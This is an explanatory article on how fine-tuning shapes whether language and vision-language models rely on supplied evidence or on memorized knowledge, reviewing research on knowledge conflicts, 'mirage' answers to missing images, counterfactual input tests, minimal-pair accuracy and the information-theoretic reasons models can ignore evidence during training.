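# How fine-tuning can teach AI models to ignore the evidence they are given

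## What does it mean for a model to ignore its evidence?

A large language model is a program that answers questions one word at a time, computing at each step which words are likely to follow the text so far. Its answers can come from knowledge stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or from material supplied with the question, such as a passage, a photograph or the result of a web search. Models sometimes ignore that material and answer as they would have without it. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product, can make this more or less likely.

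The simplest demonstration uses capital cities. The prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. A model answers London if it relies on the prompt and Warsaw if it relies on memory. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts of this kind by pairing each country with the capitals of the others. Models answered from memory more often when the country's name was common in their training text, and larger models did so more often than small ones. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, reran the test on 31 models, which gave the memorized capital 30% of the time on average. Further training greatly raised or lowered that rate, depending on the model. The instruction-following version of Ministral-3, a model family from the French company Mistral, gave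 the memorized capital 41 percentage points more often than the version it started from, while the fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave it 10 points less often. Rewording the question could also change a single model's rate by tens of points, so one percentage describes little beyond how a model responds to one form of prompt.

### What each stage of training optimizes

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The negative logarithm of that probability is called the cross-entropy loss. The model learns facts as a by-product of reducing this loss. For example, completing "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest" lowers the loss, so the weights come to store that fact.

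Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text. Developers write or collect prompts with sample answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. In instruction tuning, the most common kind, the prompts resemble users' requests, and many include a passage relevant to the answer. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) points out that only some of these examples require the passage, so training on them may not teach the model to rely on passages as much as one would expect. If a passage says that an unknown person named Emmy loved playing the violin, the model needs the passage to know which instrument she played. If the passage is about Einstein, who also loved the violin, the model can answer from memory. The loss for the word "violin" is calculated the same way in both cases.

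In preference tuning, developers collect two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. What the model learns depends on why one answer was preferred. In ordinary preference data, that may be its tone or length, regardless of whether it followed a passage. *Context-DPO* (2024) applies DPO to the problem of models ignoring their evidence. In one of its examples, a passage describes the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American citizen and Željko Komšić as the American head of state. Asked who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen, a model that follows the passage answers Komšić, and a model that follows its memory answers Charles III.

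Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward trains a model without sample answers. The model writes several attempts at a question, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model on questions about images using a typical scoring rule, which gives half a point for a correct final answer and half for putting the answer in the required format. The model makes five attempts per question, and training compares each attempt's score with the other four. The written reasoning that leads up to the answer receives no points of its own, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues stress in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

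In their ordinary form, all four stages score only the model's output, so a correct answer from memory scores the same as one drawn from the provided text. How strongly training pushes the model to use the text therefore depends on how often its memory is wrong.

### Evidence, prior answers and conflicts

Evidence here means any part of the input, other than the question itself, that bears on the right answer. Given only a question q, a model assigns a probability to each possible answer a. This distribution, p(a | q), is its prior answer. When evidence v is added, the distribution becomes p(a | q, v). For example, a model that knows the capital of Poland puts most of p(a | q) on Warsaw. The test adds a false sentence naming London as the capital and measures how much of that probability moves to London.

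The prior answer rests on parametric knowledge, which is what the model stored in its weights during pretraining and fine-tuning. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from contextual knowledge, which the input supplies, and defines a knowledge conflict as a case in which the two contradict each other. A conflict therefore requires the model to have a memorized answer. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked their models who wrote certain books, and the smaller models almost never gave the correct author when the prompt named a different one. But several of these models could not name the correct author of any book even when no false statement preceded the question, so their answers do not show that they chose the prompt over memory.

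A model ignores its evidence when p(a | q, v), the probability it gives to answer a for question q and evidence v, stays the same whatever v is. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the answers of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, depend on the image. The paper compares the model's answer distributions for two images drawn independently from those that might accompany the same question, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. The average of this divergence over questions and images is zero exactly when the answer distribution does not change with the image. The paper calls this average "grounding", a word other researchers use only for finding and reading the right part of an image. The broader name for the quantity is evidence reliance.

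Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, had already proposed a similar measure for text. Their persuasion score is the divergence between a model's answer distribution with a given passage and its answer distribution without any passage. The two measures can give conflicting results. For example, a model might decline to answer when it receives no image but give the same answer to every image it receives. Comparing its answers with and without an image would suggest that it uses the image, but comparing its answers across different images would show that it does not.

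Whether a model ignores its evidence does not depend on whether its answer is correct. If the passage gives Warsaw and the model answers Warsaw, the answer is right, but nobody can tell whether it came from the passage or the model's memory without changing the passage. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore treats a model's accuracy on a document as separate from its response to a change in the document's key facts, since training may affect the two differently. A good model should keep its answer when a change in the evidence doesn't affect the right answer, and Ye and colleagues include pairs of images with such differences.

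### Documents, tool results and written reasoning

The definition also applies when v is not an image. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) defines the same pair of distributions with a retrieved document as v. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches documents and passes them to the model.) Its experiments ask the model for its own answer with the document already in its input, which is weaker than getting an answer without the document.

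An agent is a model that works in steps and calls tools such as a search engine, so it can ignore evidence when choosing its next step as well as when giving its final answer. In *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute the probability of the reasoning and search query that an agent wrote after receiving search results, first with the results visible to the model and then with its access to them blocked. If the two probabilities are about equal, the results made little difference to that step. Guo and colleagues call it prior-driven reasoning when an agent forms a conclusion from memory and then searches mainly to confirm it.

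A model's written reasoning counts as evidence, even though the model produced it, because it is part of the text from which the model computes its answer. A reader is likely to assume that the answer follows from the reasoning. To test this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues cut the reasoning short at successive points and make the model answer immediately. If its answer is as probable after the first few words as after the whole text, the answer depends on the question alone, and the model has ignored the reasoning.

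### Misreading, disuse, invention and rejection

A model can use its evidence but misread it. Ye and colleagues showed a model a plot of labelled points and asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest one. On plots with twenty points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, was right 42.5% of the time before any extra training. It was right 61% of the time when the question named the point and an arrow marked it, so part of the difficulty was finding the point. It scored zero without the plot, so its correct answers did depend on the image.

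A different failure occurs when a model takes in the relevant fact but does not use it in its answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich with a third leg edited in, and asked how many legs the animal has. Across 197 pairs, a small Qwen model counted correctly on 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. Yet in about half the cases where it gave the familiar number, a separate classifier could recover the true number from activity in the model's middle layers. This shows that the information was present in the model, but not that the model was close to using it. Such a model may need different training from one that cannot find the point on the plot.

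Models also invent details while working from a valid input. Longpre and colleagues tested a model on a passage edited to define "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile". The model answered "the oiled bird", which is neither the passage's definition nor the real meaning, "the crazy chicken". In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of invention, usually called "hallucination", from a "mirage", in which a model describes an image that nobody supplied or treats an unrelated picture as the one the question is about. They put visual questions to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with the images removed. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. This is dangerous in practice because a failed upload can produce a fluent report instead of an error message.

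Finally, a model may be right to ignore its evidence. Longpre and colleagues altered a passage to say that the United Nations, rather than Saint Peter, guards the gates of heaven, and they grant that there is good reason for a model not to rely on such a text. Real sources also disagree. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, found that Google's top ten results gave conflicting answers to about 25% of unambiguous factual questions, so a model that accepted every page would often be wrong.

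The answer alone can't show whether a model ignored the evidence or rejected it for good reason, because in both cases the evidence changed and the answer did not. The rest of the response may show the difference. In the tests in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), every model that pointed out a conflict was also more likely to keep its stored answer. But Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave with the answer, so users don't see some of these signs.

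### Learning from evidence and using it

Whether a model uses evidence at test time is a separate question from whether it learned from that kind of evidence in training. Ye and colleagues trained a vision-language model on geometry problems after replacing every diagram with a plain gray canvas, a method called blind training. When tested with the real diagrams, the model showed about half of the improvement that training with real diagrams had produced. This improvement is called a blind gain. Most of it disappeared when the researchers removed the diagrams at test time, which shows that the model still needed images even though it had not learned from them.

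A model can also be trained with evidence and still fail to use it. Longpre and colleagues trained their models with a passage beside each question, but the models still relied on memorized answers, most often for questions they had seen in training.

### Early history, 2016 to 2021

The first clear cases came well before today's chat models, in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, looked at 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, one standard model gave the same answer to at least half of the images. They called such models "stubborn", but only as a teaching aid. The datasets encouraged this behavior because people had written the questions while looking at the pictures, and they tended to ask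 about a clock tower only when there was one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, calculated that answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. They then paired most questions with a second, similar image that had a different answer, and the winning model of that year's competition fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on the new set.

Natural language inference, a text-only task, had the same weakness. The model must decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Paid workers had written the hypotheses, and their habits of phrasing revealed the labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes a simple classifier that labelled a large share of the test sentences correctly without the premise. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019),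 Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that, on six of ten datasets, models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label.

Longpre and colleagues tested this in models that read retrieved documents. They took passages from which a model had answered correctly and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the country on which the United States declared war in 1917. Models trained on one dataset still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on another did so up to 75% of the time. For questions that were in the training data, or whose answers appeared there, the rate rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest.

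These figures do not necessarily describe current systems. Recent models score between 40% and 69% on the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. But Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks without the images. The two studies tested different models and, more importantly, used different questions, and many of the benchmark questions could be answered without the image.

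## How can we tell whether an answer depends on the evidence?

The basic method is to keep the question fixed, change the evidence, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Researchers can remove the evidence, replace it with something unrelated, or change a single fact in it. These counterfactual-input tests get stronger in that order because the model has fewer ways to pass without reading its input, but they also take more work to build. Nearly all the measurements below use images, but the same logic applies to documents and tool results.

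### Removing the evidence

In a removal test, researchers ask the question without its image, or with a blank one, and compare the model's score with its normal one. The score without the image is called the model's blind accuracy.

If a model's accuracy drops to the level of random guessing when the images are removed, the model needed the images for its correct answers on that benchmark. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models this way on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object appears in a photograph. The models scored 94% to 98% with the photographs and 50% to 57% without them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

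A high blind score is harder to interpret. The same models were also tested on A-OKVQA, whose multiple-choice questions combine a photograph with general knowledge. They scored 77% to 90% with the photographs and 38% to 51% without. Guessing among the four options would give only 25%, so the wording and the options must be enough to answer some of the questions, although Lan and colleagues describe all their scores without images as near chance. A model that can guess an answer without the photograph may still use the photograph when it has one.

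The obvious summary of a removal test is the ratio of the two scores, but this ratio gives the model credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly with the image and 50% without it. The ratio is 0.83, which makes the image look almost irrelevant. Guessing alone would score 25%, however. Only 35 points of the first score and 25 points of the second are above that level, and 25 divided by 35 is 0.71. Ye and colleagues call this corrected figure chance-corrected blind retention:

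retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

Chance is the average of 1/k over questions with k options, and zero for free-form questions. A retention of 1 means the model does equally well without the image, and 0 means it scores at chance without it.

Correcting for guessing can reverse the impression that the ratio gives. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, on BLINK, a set of visual perception tasks, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which contains mathematics problems with diagrams. The ratios were almost the same, at 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse. However, guessing scores 38% on BLINK and only 26% on MathVerse, because many BLINK questions have few options. After correction, the ratios are 0.27 and 0.66. Most of the model's above-chance performance on BLINK therefore depended on the images, while about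 two thirds of its above-chance performance on MathVerse remained without them. The corrected BLINK figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.45, but that whole interval is below the one for MathVerse.

Corrected retention depends on choosing the right chance level. On HallusionBench, which uses yes-or-no questions, the same model scored 59.8% with images and 47.5% without. If chance is set at zero, as for free-form answers, retention is 0.79. If chance is set at 50%, retention is −0.26, because the model did slightly worse than guessing without the images. Corrected retention is also unstable when the model barely beats chance with the image, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. InternVL3-9B, another open model, was only 2.6 points above chance on one set of multiple-choice questions, and its retention was −2.4, with an interval from −18 to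 6.5.

### The mirage study

Accuracy doesn't measure what a model writes when the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues, at Stanford, studied this in March 2026 with Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting, license plates and satellite views. The researchers attached no image and didn't mention its absence in the prompt. They used GPT-5 to flag replies that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted all other replies as mirages. The average mirage rate of more than 60% given earlier comes from this test. The University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, a teaching page about the study, lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1.

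The models invented specific details, which differed from model to model. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide that did not exist, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate it had not been shown. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt in this experiment falsely stated that one image was attached, imitating the information that software adds to real uploads, so it gave the model some reason to respond as if there were a picture.

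Small changes in wording had large effects. Most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers told them to base their statements on the visual evidence. The companies' chat applications detected a missing image more often than the programming interfaces did, but that advantage disappeared when the prompt included a line stating that there was one attachment. A mirage rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Developers run similar checks on text. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, one of the company's tests has 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders.

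In the study's second experiment, as noted earlier, leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical ones at the upper end. These ratios are not corrected for chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions about radiology images, and a model that scores 70% on such questions would keep 71% of its score by guessing at random. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, a ratio of 0.67. Correcting for chance lowers the ratio to about 0.52, which means that about half of the model's above-chance performance still needed no image.

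The researchers then tested how well a model could do with only the text. They used a small version of Qwen2.5, with three billion parameters, that cannot accept images. They removed the X-rays from 100,000 questions in the public training set of ReXVQA, the largest public benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, and fine-tuned the model on the text that remained. On a held-out test set, this model scored higher than all the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of its answers, some of which were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

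The small model had practiced on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test, so it could learn how the questions were written and which answers tended to be right. A radiologist would not normally have that advantage. The result does not mean that the radiologists or the other models ignored the X-rays, but it does show that a top score on ReXVQA is no evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The early sentence-pair datasets had the same weakness.

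### Silent removal and open guessing

To find questions that don't need the image, people who build benchmarks often tell a model that there is no image and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions twice without the images, once with no comment and once with a sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the added sentence on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was lower in 23 subjects and higher in 5.

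This seems odd at first, because the second prompt only adds true information. The researchers propose that the model works in two ways. When it is told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. Otherwise it behaves as though it had an image and describes a plausible one, drawing on associations that it would not use when openly guessing. For example, a question about a microscope slide may strongly suggest the kind of slide that usually comes with it, and slides of that kind often have the same answer. Some of these associations may come from the benchmark itself. When given no images, Gemini 3 Pro did better if the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark's structure or had seen leaked questions during training.

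The study did not examine the model's internal activity, and it describes its account of the mechanism as inferential. The added sentence may only have made GPT-5.1 less willing to commit to an answer. In either case, benchmark builders who filter questions by telling a model the image is missing and asking it to guess will leave in many questions that a model can answer without the image. A removal test that announces the missing image will also underestimate how much of the score comes from the text.

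When a test removes the image without telling the model, some models detect that it is missing and decline to answer. An accuracy score counts these refusals as errors, so the model appears to depend heavily on images even if it could have guessed well without them. A removal test should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. It tests every model without images and without telling them the images are missing, discards each question that any model answers correctly, and compares the models on the rest. With three models, this left 23% to 26% of the questions on each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

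These drops exaggerate the problem, because B-Clean also discards questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the procedure would discard about half of even a perfect benchmark. All the models were unlucky or misled on the questions that remain, which may help explain why 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. Lucky guesses could also inflate a count by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46% of their questions.

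### Replacing the evidence

A model could pass a removal test by noticing that something is missing. A test that replaces the image with an unrelated one is harder to pass, because the model has to check whether the picture fits the question. Ahmed and colleagues presented each of their questions with the right image, a black image, a different image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an image of another kind. They counted how often a model answered as if the image supported the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 74% with black images, 38% with wrong images of the same kind and 24% with images of another kind. A test that used only black images would have greatly overstated how often this model made the mistake with real but mismatched images. Across all three kinds of bad input, the rate fell from 45% for the version with 7 billion parameters to 39% for 32 billion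 and 28% for 72 billion.

A wrong image may still be a legitimate basis for an answer. For example, the question of whether the heart looks enlarged can be answered from any chest X-ray. An audit of 3,000 training pairs of the same kind found only two in which the wrong image plausibly supported an answer, but people found such cases hard to judge. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to wrong images of the same kind, compared with only 13 of 140 replies to black images.

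Scoring can also introduce errors. Asadi and colleagues' judge read only the reply, so if the image had been swapped, it would count an accurate description of the new image as a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues gave their main judge a caption of the image the model received. They compared both kinds of judge with human labels on 420 replies. Each caught about 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of the cases flagged by the judge with captions and 48% of those flagged by the judge without them. Published mirage rates are therefore probably too high.

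This matters for the figures on newer models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 inputs of the same four types and judged the replies only by whether they expressed uncertainty. Their published rates are shares of all inputs, including the quarter that had the right image, so no model could score above 75%. Multiplying by 4/3 gives the share of bad inputs on which a model failed:

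| Model | Ordinary prompt | Model must first classify the image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |

In the last column, the prompt asked the model to label the image as related to the question, unrelated or blank, and the model failed if it labelled an unrelated or blank image as related. Part of the improvement comes from this change in scoring, since the classification test does not penalize a correct description of the wrong picture. The rest suggests that these models can often tell when an image does not fit but do not check unless prompted to.

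The figures for the ordinary prompt may be unreliable, because the same conversion gives 98% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Ahmed and colleagues measured 45% for that model with their better-informed judge. A low rate can also be misleading. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, failed on only 12% of bad inputs in the classification test, but that was because it labelled nearly every image as unrelated, including the right ones. A mirage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model wrongly rejects good images.

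### Hiding part of the image

Hiding most of an image can reduce a model's accuracy much less than removing the image entirely. When Lan and colleagues blacked out three quarters of each photograph, their seven models still scored 76% to 81% on POPE, although the same models had scored close to chance without any image. Results were similar on the two other benchmarks, with scores of 64% to 72% on A-OKVQA and 66% to 81% on MME, a broad test of perception and knowledge.

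General information about the scene probably explains much of this. A quarter of a photograph may be enough to show that it was taken in a kitchen, and kitchens usually have sinks. The model is then using the image, but not the part the question is about. In some cases the object itself may also remain visible.

To separate these possibilities, Lan and colleagues took photographs containing an object and blacked out only that object. The models still said it was there in 67% to 94% of cases. When a black box covered the object and its immediate surroundings, they said so in 44% to 84%. Neither result is clearly a mistake. Blacking out only the object leaves its outline, and a person who saw a glove-shaped patch on a baseball player's hand would also say there was a glove.

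The researchers therefore used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the correct answer became "no". The six models in this test still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases, with Qwen3-VL-4B doing best and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B worst. This is stronger evidence of a failure than the masking results, because the relevant part of the image was visible and showed something else.

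Changing the evidence can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Lan and colleagues also measured the decision margin, which is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". Removing or replacing the object lowered the margin even where the model still said "yes", so the object had contributed to the answer. But the margin generally stayed well above its level without any image, which is consistent with the rest of the scene supporting the answer. A later section applies a similar comparison to agents by masking their search results.

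### Changing one fact

The strictest test uses a minimal pair, which is two inputs with the same question but evidence that differs in one fact, so that the right answers differ. In one pair from Ye and colleagues, the question is about the x-coordinate of the lowest point on a plot. That point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the second, with everything else the same, so the right answer changes from −1 to 6.

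A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both halves correctly. Write C(j, 1) = 1 if the model is right on the first half of pair j and 0 if it is wrong, and define C(j, 2) in the same way for the second half. Over N pairs, pair accuracy is

PairAcc = (1/N) × Σ C(j, 1) × C(j, 2)

A deterministic model that ignores the image scores zero on every pair. It receives the same question twice, so it gives the same answer twice. No answer is right for both halves, so at least one of C(j, 1) and C(j, 2) is 0, and so is their product. This is true however much the model knows and however predictable the question is. With ordinary accuracy, a model that always gave the answer to the first half would score 50%.

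The proof requires a deterministic model, such as one that always outputs its most probable answer. A model that samples its answers at random can pass a pair by luck. If it ignores the image and gives the first answer with probability p and the second with probability r, it passes with probability p × r. Since p + r cannot exceed 1, this probability is at most 1/4. A model that answers yes or no with equal probability reaches that limit on yes/no pairs.

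Pair accuracy is also stricter than ordinary accuracy for models that do use the images. If a model is right on 80% of the individual images, its pair accuracy can range from 60%, if every error falls in a different pair, to 80%, if the errors fall in the same pairs. On 600 pairs of plots where the task was to give the coordinate of a named point, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 45.5% and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 76.8%.

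Without images, Google's Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions from a public training set, and InternVL3-9B kept about half, but both scored exactly zero on the minimal pairs. The proof guarantees that zero, so we learn nothing new about the two models from it. It does show the practical advantage of pairs, which is that researchers don't need to estimate how much of the score comes from guessing.

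A low score on minimal pairs can also mislead, because the model may have either ignored the changed fact or misread it. For example, the small Qwen model that miscounted the legs of edited animals would have a very low pair accuracy, even though its internal activity often contained the true number.

Editing an image can also leave traces, and a model might respond to those instead of the changed fact. Ye and colleagues drew both plots with a program, then trained four simple classifiers to tell them apart using features such as file size and image statistics. On the 20-point plots that they used for their main result, none of the classifiers did much better than chance. This rules out traces that those classifiers could detect, but others may remain. Traces are harder to avoid in photographs, because an image generator may alter more than the intended object.

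A model could also learn to change its answer whenever anything in the image changes. To catch this, Ye and colleagues changed the image but not the right answer in a third of the pairs they built for training and testing. The zero guarantee does not apply to these pairs, because a model that ignores the image can give the same correct answer to both halves. They are useful only alongside pairs in which the right answer changes.

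### From test inputs to ordinary use

Blank and damaged images are unusual inputs, so a model's behavior on them may not be a good guide to what it does with a normal photograph. Lan and colleagues found a clear sign of this when they added "unknown" as a third option to yes/no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time when heavy noise covered the image, 5% when three quarters of the image was black, and never when there was no image. The figures for Gemma-3-12B were 78%, 9% and 0%. Both models chose "unknown" least often when they had the least information, so they seem to have reacted more to how the image looked than to how much they could learn from it.

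The normal case is also the hardest to observe, because an answer that matches both the image and the model's guess could have come from either. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can directly observe a mirage when the image is present. The paper labels answers given with the image by comparing them with answers given without it, and treats the labels as a proxy. A minimal pair avoids this problem by including an image for which the guess would be wrong, but the result shows how the model behaves on that image, not on the original.

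A model can respond to the evidence and still misread it. For example, when the lowest point in a plot moves from −1 to 6, the model's answer might move from −1 to 4. Measures that compare answer distributions would count this as evidence reliance, while pair accuracy would count it as a failure. Reporting both lets researchers distinguish a model that ignores the evidence from one that misreads it.

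Finally, a model may score well without the evidence because the questions can be answered without it. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues used, which included chest X-rays and scanned documents, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points. Where the gain is only 1 point, accuracy can hardly distinguish a model that uses the image from one that ignores it. Asadi and colleagues therefore claim only that current benchmarks often can't show whether models use images, not that models never use them.

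All these tests examine a finished model. Later sections return to blind training, which tests what a model learned from, and to the tests that cut a model's written reasoning short.

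## Why can a model that ignores its evidence still score well in training?

Training scores only the model's output, so ignoring the evidence lowers the score only when the evidence would have led to a better answer. For questions about images, Ahmed and colleagues calculated that ignoring the image raises the usual cross-entropy loss by exactly the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. This increase is small when most answers can be guessed from the question alone.

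### The cost of ignoring the image

Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible answers to a question have true probabilities p(a), the entropy of the answer in bits is

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Entropy is 0 when one answer is certain, 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 2 bits when four are.

Let Q, V and A stand for the question, image and right answer of a randomly chosen training example. H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who has only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the average uncertainty for someone who also has the image. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information:

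I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

It is zero when the image adds nothing to the question, and it is never negative.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities r(a) to answers whose true frequencies are p(a). Its average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, then splits into two parts:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ r)

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, reaches its minimum of zero when r equals p. The best possible model therefore matches the true frequencies, and its loss equals their entropy.

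A model that uses the image can match the true answer frequencies for each combination of question and image, so its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q, V). A model that ignores the image must give the same probabilities whichever image comes with the question. It does best by matching the answer frequencies across all those images, so its lowest possible loss is H(A | Q). The difference between these two losses is I(A; V | Q).

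Ahmed and colleagues call this quantity "text-sufficiency", which is confusing because a larger value means the text suffices less. The proof doesn't depend on V being an image, so V could equally be a passage or a search result.

The proof applies to an average over all the questions the data source could produce. On a finite training set, ignoring the image can increase the loss even less. If each question appears only once, a model with enough capacity can memorize every answer and reach zero loss without using the images. The paired images from Goyal, Khot and colleagues make this harder because the same question has a different answer for each image in a pair.

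### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 100 questions about images. The wording alone determines the answer to 90 of them, such as how many sides the triangle has. The other 10 each have two equally likely answers, such as whether a door is open or closed, and the correct one depends on the image.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions about images. It can answer 90 of them without the images, but the other 10 each have two answers that are equally likely without the image. A model that reads the images can get all 100 right with zero loss. A model that ignores them gets the 90 right and, on average, 5 of the other 10, so it scores 95%. Its uncertainty is 0 bits on each of the 90 and 1 bit on each of the 10, which averages 0.1 bit per question.

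The same accuracy can come with a different loss. Suppose instead that every question has two possible answers and the image shows which is right, but one of them is right 95% of the time. Always giving that answer also scores 95%, but the lowest possible loss without the image is 0.29 bits per question, almost three times as high.

For real questions, how much the image helps depends on the subject. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests of five commercial models, average accuracy on scanned documents was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On microscope images it was 57% without and 60% with, and on a set of expert medical questions it was 41% without and 43% with. A model of that ability would therefore lose little on the microscope and medical questions by ignoring the image. The images may still contain useful information that the models failed to read.

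The paper argues that more training on the same kind of data cannot separate a model that reads the image from one that ignores it. This is strictly true only when I(A; V | Q) is zero. If it is 0.1 bit, the model with the lowest loss reads the image, and perfect training would find that model. Real training stops earlier, so the outcome also depends on which answers the model learns first.

### Gradient starvation

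Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. With cross-entropy, the signal from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the right answer. An example with p at 99% provides one fiftieth as much signal as an example with p at 50%.

The language part of a vision-language model has usually had extensive pretraining on text before it is connected to images, so it may learn early on to predict many answers from the question. In the example above, suppose the model starts at p = 0.5 on all 100 questions, so the signals add up to 50. Once the model has learned the 90 answers that the wording fixes, those questions contribute almost nothing, and the other 10 contribute 5. The pictures of triangles could also have taught the model to count sides, but doing so would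 now barely lower the loss.

This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. In one version of the task, the network needs both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes the horizontal coordinate just sufficient on its own, and the network stops using the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

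The paper also proves that when the learning of two features is coupled, strengthening the dominant feature in the data weakens the trained network's response to the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network that behaves almost linearly in its weights. Large vision-language models satisfy none of these assumptions, so the theorem supports the argument only by analogy.

Other work found similar behavior in networks with several kinds of input. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposes that these networks come to rely on whichever input they learn from fastest. That hypothesis was about networks with a separate loss for each input, but *MILES* (2025) reports the same pattern in networks trained on a single joint loss.

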